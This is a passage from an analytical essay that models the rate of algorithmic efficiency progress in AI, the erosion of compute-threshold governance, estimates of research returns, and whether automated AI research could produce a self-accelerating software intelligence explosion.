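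How long a small developer takes to match the leader's current model depends on how much less it can spend. Suppose its budget is fixed at 1% of the leader's current budget, computing gets 1.3x cheaper each year, and both developers use the same methods. If software improves 3x a year, the small developer needs ln(100)/ln(3 × 1.3), or 3.4 years. At 10x a year, it needs 1.8 years. If both developers' budgets instead grow 3.5x a year, the delay falls to 1.8 years at 3x and 1.2 years at 10x, but the small developer never catches up with the leader's newest model.

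Actual delays can be even shorter. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that open-weight models lag the frontier by a few months to a year. Some developers of these models have far more than 1% of a leader's budget, and followers also benefit from catch-up progress, which may be faster than progress at the frontier.

When a company lowers its prices, more people can use a capability, but the company can still refuse a request or close an account. Cheaper training lets more groups train their own models, and no company can restrict their use in this way. The same is true for groups that download an open model.

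Rules based on training compute use FLOP as a stand-in for capability, but software progress reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. Suppose training runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty that Forethought discusses, and a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. Developers could train an equivalent model under the cap after about two years if efficiency improves 3x a year, one year at 10x, or seven months at 60x. If the newer methods help mainly in larger runs, a strict cap would stay effective for longer.

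*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) distinguishes two problems with such a cap. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold on monitored clusters, and dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. At the extreme, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and control through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but the problem follows arithmetically from any of the published rates, which differ only in how much time they leave.

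A fixed threshold meant to single out the most advanced developers also catches more ordinary models over time. With training budgets growing 5x a year, a company now at 1/25 of the threshold would cross it in two years, even if its model were by then unremarkable. The same threshold misses efficient models with capabilities that once required a training run above it. Lowering the threshold would catch those efficient models, but it would also catch even more ordinary ones.

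Barnett concludes that to restrain AI for more than a few months, a government would also have to restrict some research. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could at least try to locate chips that had spread too widely. Restricting training after a dangerous model exists would also come too late, since a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

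## How much research effort does each gain take?

Between 1998 and 2018, better algorithms made software for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling, about 9x more efficient, or 1.12x a year. Image recognition models became about 2.5x more efficient a year from 2012 to 2022, but research effort was also growing faster in that field. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. Its figures imply that this number grew about 1.9x a year in computer vision and only 1.08x in linear programming. Relative to the growth in effort, efficiency grew at about the same rate in both fields.

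The same question applies to language models. An AI company that doubles its efficiency each year with a constant team uses the same research effort for each doubling, whereas one that also doubles its research effort each year uses twice as much for each doubling as for the last.

### Researchers, chips and AI labour

AI companies improve their software with human researchers, compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, uses data on OpenAI since late 2022 to estimate that spending on compute grew about 3.7x a year and staff about 2.3x. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a forum comment, uses similar figures of 4x a year for hardware and 2x for labour. The comment lowers its labour figure to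 1.6x because people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

These are rough proxies. Staff counts include people who don't do research, and total compute spending is not the same as spending on experiments.

AI labour is harder to count. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the formula

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where L is total research labour, H is human labour, A is software efficiency, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The formula assumes an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and Whitfill and Wu treat AI's contribution before 2025 as zero. If AI does a growing share of the work, staff counts understate the growth in labour, and estimates based on them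 make research look more productive than it is.

### The returns to research

Returns to research (r) are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Doubling the input doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Whether r is above or below 1 matters for whether AI research could accelerate itself, a question covered later.

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

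growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because duplicated work makes it less than 1. The exponent β determines how much progress slows as efficiency rises and the easier ideas run out. The ratio λ/β is r.

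If efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A, the right side of the equation must also stay constant. With research input growing at a rate g_I, this requires

λ × g_I = β × g_A

so r = g_A / g_I. Both rates are natural-log rates. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, without knowing λ or β separately.

A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, but r can still be high. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell steeply, but r was still around 5, because density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times.

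### A worked example

For AI companies, the research input combines labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill weight their growth rates by each one's share of research spending:

r = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

- g_K is the growth rate of compute, 1.3 a year (3.7x).
- g_L is the growth rate of labour, 0.85 a year (2.3x).
- s is compute's share of research spending, about two thirds. In a competitive market, this share should equal the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%.

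Combined research input therefore grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Software progress of 3x a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10, so r is 1.10/1.15, or 0.96. At 10x a year, the growth rate is 2.30 and r is 2.0.

| Software progress per year | r, counting labour and compute | r, counting labour only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2x | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3x | 0.96 | 1.3 |
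| 10x | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 50x | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Uncertainty about the yearly rate affects r far more than uncertainty about compute's share. Ho and Whitfill put that share between 0.59 and 0.75, which moves r only from 0.99 to 0.93 at 3x a year. The 80% interval for software progress in Epoch AI's survey, 2x to 50x, moves r from 0.6 to 3.4. According to the survey, a correction from 3x to 10x would raise r "several-fold", but under this formula r rises only 2.1-fold because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor.

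Other corrections lower r. If each dollar buys 1.4x as much compute every year as the year before, research input grew faster than spending, and r for a 3x annual efficiency gain falls from 0.96 to 0.8. Correcting for scale-dependent gains could lower r by more. Epoch AI points out in its survey that estimates of r wrongly credit research with the part of the gain that comes from larger training runs. If only 1.6x of a measured 3x gain came from new methods, r would be 0.4.

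The last column shows why it matters which inputs count. The forum comment makes the same point with its own figures, in which algorithms improve 3–4x a year, labour grows 1.6x and hardware 4x. If labour produced nearly all of the improvement, a small increase in effort led to a large gain, but if hardware did, more labour would add little without more chips.

### What the estimates show

Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time, which gave them 255 data points. They measured research input by the number of tests that contributors ran each day to check proposed changes. They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps.

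The fit gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. The estimate of r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works best when inputs and outputs have both grown steadily for a long time. A few years of data on OpenAI may not meet that condition either.

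For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors. They started from a broad prior, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that single observation.

| Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | ±0.15 (standard error) |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
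| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |

Only the interval for SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles, is entirely above 1. But this is probably the weakest estimate in the table. Its source says that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues turned this into a rate by assuming that efficiency doubled every two years, like chips under Moore's law.

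Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on the chess result because the chess data are much better. It also warns that the figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure savings in training compute and data. Forecasting how many AI researchers a company could run requires figures for savings in the compute used to run them instead.

Economic forecasters already use these estimates. *GATE* uses 1.25 as its default for software, citing Erdil and colleagues, and treats the exponent for diminishing returns as uncertain by about a factor of ten.

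Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, with published papers as the research input. Their central estimate of r is above 1 and higher than for vision or reinforcement learning, but the intervals are wide and overlap. Paper counts miss ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision. Similarly, counting only companies' research leaves out academic research. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

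Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared efficiency gains in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a model at a given accuracy fell 18x between 2012 and 2017. They conclude that software efficiency probably grows faster than the research effort behind it, which means an r above 1. Because they measure effort by the number of researchers, one could object that growing experiment budgets produced some of the gains.

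A 2026 analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas is more pessimistic. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improving AI and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues also estimate a positive β, meaning that ideas get harder to find, in every field they studied, including those where r is above 1. Garicano and Imas's conclusion makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely, but the newsletter gives no value or interval for r, so it isn't clear by how much, or how far their result differs from the others.

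These data may not be able to show that research effort drives progress at all. Erdil and colleagues tested this for the whole US economy and could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. For Stockfish, they found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004), though contributors may also have run more tests when the project looked promising. The other fields have only one data point each, which is too few to test for an effect.

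### Can labour replace experiments?

An AI company that automated its research could vastly increase its research labour within months, but not its supply of chips. The value of the extra labour depends on how well it can substitute for experiments, which require chips. More or better researchers might design experiments more carefully, discard bad ideas earlier and learn more from small runs. But ideas eventually need testing, and some flaws only show up in large runs.

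Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies use σ% more compute per worker. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L into a single research input F:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

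where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the two have equal weight and start at the same level, and a company then gets 1,000 times more labour with the same compute. The research input rises 330x if σ is 2.58, 32x if σ is 1, and only 2x if σ is 0.5. At σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all.

#### The compute behind published innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and, for each one, added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

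About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so checking the result doesn't require a full training run. This supports the view that labour can replace compute, since many useful ideas evidently didn't depend on large experiments.

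Compute per innovation grew 2.53x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86x to 3.38x, among innovations that used more than negligible compute. This gives some support to the view that good ideas now need larger experiments, though researchers may just be using the chips they have. Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, so the published experiments have become smaller relative to frontier runs.

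Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. A company has to pay for all of these before it can trust a new method in an expensive training run. But researchers with less compute could have run their experiments more efficiently, so the totals are neither a minimum nor a maximum for what the discoveries required. The totals also exclude post-training and the internal work of closed labs.

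#### Why one dataset gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. Their first version relates research compute per employee (K/H) to the ratio of wages (w) to the price of compute (p):

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies more than proportionally increased their compute per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes.

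The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Each FLOP got cheaper, but frontier runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

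Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were right, controlling for the size of training runs wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. The second requires data on research compute that Whitfill and Wu didn't have, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments is therefore the same in all 27 observations, so the data can't show how companies adjust that number when prices change. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

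The first result is also less stable than its standard error suggests. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards gives a σ of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

#### Do efficiency gains make experiments cheaper?

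Eth and Davidson argue that a shortage of compute need not stop progress, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules out this saving. The same improvement makes the frontier model more capable, but a test at a tenth of that model's training compute takes as much compute as before. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn enough from models of a fixed capability or have to keep testing near the frontier.

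Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, σ = 1, in which labour can partly make up for missing compute. With compute fixed, only labour can grow, and it makes up a third of the research input, so the effective r falls by two-thirds. The 0.96 in the worked example becomes 0.32, and the 2.0 becomes 0.67. Software progress would have to exceed 30x a year for the effective r to reach 1.

Some historical evidence supports the view that software progress depends on chips. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers explore more complex algorithms. But both could also have improved quickly for separate reasons.

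Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the question by giving groups of researchers randomly sized compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. This would separate the effect of compute from the effect of skill, since good researchers tend to have more compute. But testing the resulting methods at frontier scale would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies could provide.

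## Could the gains accelerate themselves?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In the modern version of his argument, better software is enough. A company that uses AI systems as researchers finds a more efficient algorithm, runs more of those systems on the same chips, and finds the next improvement sooner. If progress keeps speeding up this way without new chips or more people, it is called a software intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow from automation alone, because improvements also get harder to find.

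### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. A company whose software becomes twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers. Let S be the total research done so far. By the definition of r, the returns to research, efficiency doubles r times whenever S doubles:

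A ∝ S^r

The time between doublings follows from this:

1. To double A, the company has to multiply S by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. Research is also going twice as fast as it was one doubling earlier, because its rate is proportional to A.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% more time than the last, so progress slows. At exactly r = 1, doublings come at regular intervals, which is exponential growth.

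| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling compared with the first | Ten doublings, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35x as long | 14x as long | 53 |
| 1 | Same | Same | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89x as long | 0.35x as long | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.71x as long | 0.04x as long | 3.3 |

If the first doubling takes three months, a thousandfold gain takes about 19 months at r = 1.2 and more than 13 years at r = 0.7. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, a little over two years at r = 1.2. No real system will become infinitely efficient, so some assumption in this calculation has to fail before then.

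The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the exponent shrinks to λ × (1/r − 1), where λ comes from Jones's equation. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 6% less time than the one before, instead of 11%. Duplication slows either the acceleration or the fading, but it doesn't change which one happens.

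Progress can speed up sharply at first even if the speedup later fades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the point at which a company's AIs alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Because the two have different strengths, together they might make perhaps 10x as much progress as the humans alone. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every eight months and research effort then jumps tenfold. At r = 0.7, the first doubling takes about three and a half weeks. Efficiency doubles eight times in all in just under two years, a 256x gain, before the pace falls back to its old level. At the old pace, efficiency would have grown 7x over the same period. Duplicated work would make the burst much smaller. With the λ of 0.39 estimated for the chess program Stockfish, ten times more effort speeds up progress only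 2.5x.

### Adding experiments

Most AI research also needs compute for experiments. If labour can partly make up for missing compute, research input is K^s × L^(1−s), where K is compute for experiments, L is labour and s is compute's share. With K fixed, a doubling of efficiency doubles L but raises research input only by 2^(1−s). Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − (1−s)) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if

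r > 1/(1 − s)

The last column below shows how fast software would have to improve each year to imply the required r, given OpenAI's growth rates from the previous section (3.7x a year for compute and 2.3x for staff).

| Compute's share of research input | r needed | Software progress needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.3x |
| A quarter | 1.33 | 3.6x |
| A half | 2 | 8.6x |
| Two thirds | 3 | over 30x |

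The required rate rises quickly for two reasons. The threshold goes up, and counting compute as an input means past research effort grew faster, which lowers the r implied by any given rate of progress. Two people who agree that software improves 4x a year can therefore disagree about whether it could accelerate itself. At the share of two thirds used in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, acceleration would be unlikely given most published rates.

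This calculation assumes that an experiment always takes the same amount of compute. If better algorithms reduce that amount in proportion, as Eth and Davidson argue, both inputs double whenever efficiency doubles. The compute share then drops out of the calculation, and the threshold returns to 1.

### Is efficiency outrunning research effort?

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson published the best-known argument that the threshold is within reach. They assume AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading company. They argue that soon after such AI exists, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would speed up at once, and r would determine whether it kept speeding up.

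To estimate r, they collected rates of efficiency improvement from several fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every 4 to 6 months in translation, every 4 months in Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers only a short period. They put the most weight on language models, where training efficiency doubled about every 8 months and the cost of running a model of fixed quality halved about every 3.6 months. They chose a rate between these two, a doubling every 6 months (4x a year), and used it for both training and running efficiency.

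With staff growing 2.3x a year, efficiency gains of 4x a year imply an r of about 1.6. But the 3.6-month figure is a price trend, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that it includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The 8-month figure alone gives an r of 1.2, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin. If compute makes up two thirds of research input, 4x a year also gives an r of 1.2, but r must then exceed 3. The case for an explosion therefore depends heavily on experiments needing less compute as algorithms improve.

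Eth and Davidson see some reasons to think their estimate is too low. It leaves out gains that give AI new abilities, such as the training that turned a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and they think these may matter more than efficiency. They also expect companies to keep adding chips in practice. They conclude that the feedback is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and that the first AI that can fully automate the research could lead to far more advanced systems within months.

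### From better models back to better research

The simple model treats better software as more copies of the same researcher. Cunningham and colleagues instead follow the effect of better algorithms through AI capability and back to research. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is r. They put growth in efficiency and in research effort both at about 3x a year, so r is 1.
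- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Doubling effective compute therefore adds about 4.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it properly.

The loop sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

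For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9%, per point. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, a little over half the value needed for a self-sustaining loop.

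Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they think the loop is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The result also depends on the yearly rate of software progress. At 10x a year instead of 3x, with the same growth in research effort, the return to research is 2.1. The loop then needs only about 7% per point, so the rough estimate of 9% is enough. The break-even rate is about 7x a year, well within the published range.

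In a September 2026 guest post for Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam estimates a much larger gap, with the loop needing to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures can produce a gap of that size. The researchers treat the fourfold gain as a gain in all research productivity, but warn that the true effect is smaller because labour is only part of the input. If labour makes up a third, four times as much labour raises research input only 1.6x. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger, or about eleven times stronger if AI only doubles the productivity of labour.

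Naam's other evidence is about reliability. On real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. At that rate, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time, if failures were independent. Naam expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but thinks it would still face diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. The reliability figures help in judging when AI could take over the research, but they provide little evidence about r after that, so the case against acceleration depends on the 5–10x estimate.

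### Tasks that AI cannot do

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects to treating better AI as equivalent to more AI. He points out that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute used to run it.

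An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that only humans can do slow down the research as a whole. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same number of chips has to run all of it. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

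For efficiency, the return is 1.07, calculated from software progress of about 2.5x a year and growth in research staff of about 2.4x a year. The 2.5x figure is a weighted average of four published estimates. Half the weight goes to the estimate based on the fall in the price of running open models on science questions, adjusted for hardware.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR timed skilled people doing, and from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks follow the statistical pattern he fits to them, each doubling automates about 60% of the work left to humans. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and gets a return of 3.45.

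That figure comes from a pattern fitted to only the 15 tasks that took longer than four hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
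| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

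The range for efficiency progress is therefore the most important choice in the model, and it can be disputed in both directions. It runs from about 1.5x to 7.5x a year, so it excludes the 10x that Epoch AI's survey gives as a best guess. One of the four estimates in the average, about 1.1x a year, counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Without it, the efficiency return would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting compute for experiments as part of research effort would instead lower the return to 0.8.

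The model also leaves out experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it also omits some possibilities that would make an explosion easier. In the model, humans always keep some tasks, however good AI becomes, and AI that surpasses the best people at choosing research directions counts only as an efficiency gain on that task.

### Does growth in compute inflate r?

Estimates of r come from years in which training runs grew quickly, so they include scale-dependent gains that would not recur with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection and illustrates its size with made-up numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. The company can measure the improvement in two ways:

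- With growing compute, it asks how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3x.
- With fixed compute, it first trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5x.

The second figure is the right one for a software intelligence explosion, in which the company could not follow each discovery with a larger training run. Davidson considers the difference small because he thinks companies compare new algorithms with recent ones every few months. The gain measured for each new method then includes the effect of only a short period of compute growth, whereas a study that compares today's models with LSTMs includes many years of compute growth in the transformer's gain.

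But even the correction in his example could change the answer. The first gain is 3.3x before rounding, and reducing it to 2.5x lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, and the gains would fade instead of accelerating.

Measuring more often would reduce the bias. If the company compared its methods every four months, compute would grow only 1.4x between comparisons. Assuming that a single new method causes the bias and that its advantage grows as a power of compute, the measured gain would be about 10% too high instead of a third. Correcting for this would lower an r of 1.2 only to about 1.1.

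Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the comparison at fixed compute. His reply also doesn't solve the problem for estimates of r from public data, which often cover a decade or more. Forethought allowed for a much larger effect in its September article on data. If algorithms improved only half as fast with constant training compute, r would halve, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

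An explosion that began after years of further scaling might have more useful algorithms available to it. Forethought suggests in its notes on scale dependence that many algorithms that are useless in training runs of 10^27 FLOP might be worth using at 10^32. There is no evidence yet on how many such algorithms exist.

### Running out of data

AI progress has relied on rapidly growing datasets, which can't keep growing at the same pace. Forethought replies that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which reduces the need for data as well as compute. Researchers can also run more experiments on the same dataset.

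Data quality is a more serious problem. Until now, developers have mostly improved their data by filtering out bad text or paying experts to demonstrate their skills. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods can only raise data quality to about the level of the best human work. To go further, AI would have to create better examples than any it has seen. Forethought thinks this is harder but possible, since models can learn from their own longer reasoning, and difficult problems are often easier to set and check than to solve.

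New methods also make old training data less useful. Today's models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, forum answers and programs that discuss or use it. If AI invented a successor, the only text about it at first would be a few AI-written papers, which would not be enough for a model that needs many examples to learn. AI could write a large amount of teaching material, but this would take extra time and compute, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

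Forethought's main reply is that both problems slow every step by about the same factor. If every doubling takes 50% longer, the ratio of one doubling time to the next stays the same, so progress that would have accelerated still does. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

In the equations above, this is correct only if the slowdown is a constant factor. Suppose instead that half of the past 3x a year, on a log scale, came from bringing data up to human level, and that this source runs out. Progress would then fall to 1.7x a year, and r, with compute and labour both counted, would fall from 0.96 to 0.48. Forethought notes that data in many areas is already close to the best human level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small, but Forethought presents no measurements of this.

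A shortage of training data could also delay the start. Models have plenty of code to learn from but much less material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run, so companies might have to create training tasks for most parts of AI research before they could automate it.

### Waiting for training to finish

A new generation of AI can take months to train, and it can't help with research until it is ready. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains can shorten training too. With a 4x gain, a company could double a model's effective compute and still finish in half the time. If it repeated this every generation, starting with a three-month run, the training times would be 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to no more than six months.

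This works only if each generation brings another 4x gain, and only half of that gain (on a log scale) goes into making the model better. Companies could also make some improvements without a full training run, as they already do with many post-training techniques.

Progress can still accelerate for a while even if the time per generation can't shrink. If each generation takes three months and successive gains are 2x, 4x, 8x and 16x, efficiency rises 1,024x in a year. But Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time when each cycle takes a fixed time, however large the gains. A fixed training time therefore rules out the most extreme kind of explosion, but a very fast one remains possible.

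### Ceilings and growth spurts

Software can't become more efficient forever, because it will always need some minimum amount of computation. As it approaches that limit, r has to fall, whatever its starting value. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the distance to the limit as one of three main factors, along with the initial jump in research speed and the returns to research. They estimate a 60% probability that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one.

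How much software must improve to deliver three years of progress depends on what counts as progress. Three years of software gains alone, at 3x a year, is a 27-fold improvement. Also replacing three years of growth in training compute, at 5x a year, would require software to become about 3,400 times more efficient. Nobody knows the limit on software efficiency. Forethought treats people as proof that it is possible to learn from far less data than current AI needs, but this doesn't show how little compute is enough.

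Individual parts of the process can reach a limit much earlier. If a company's code already uses half of its chips' capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts like this, where a program can quickly check whether a change worked, and less with designing new architectures. They call the likely result a "growth spurt". Suppose two steps each use half of the compute and AI makes only the first more efficient. A 10x gain on that step cuts total compute by a factor of 1.8, and even an infinite gain would cut it only by a factor of 2. Further progress then depends on whether AI can improve the second step too.

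Acceleration might also stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at work that is harder to check. Forethought replies that trained networks often fail in new domains but learning algorithms usually transfer well. The AlphaZero program, for instance, uses the same learning algorithm to master chess and Go. An AI that discovered a better way to learn from few examples could apply it to other work once it had data from that work.

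### If companies keep buying chips

These thresholds assume a fixed stock of chips, but better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so together they can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

Even without any acceleration, growing compute could keep software progress fast. If AI does all the research and the compute for running it grows at a constant rate g_K, the basic model with r below 1 settles into steady growth in efficiency at the rate

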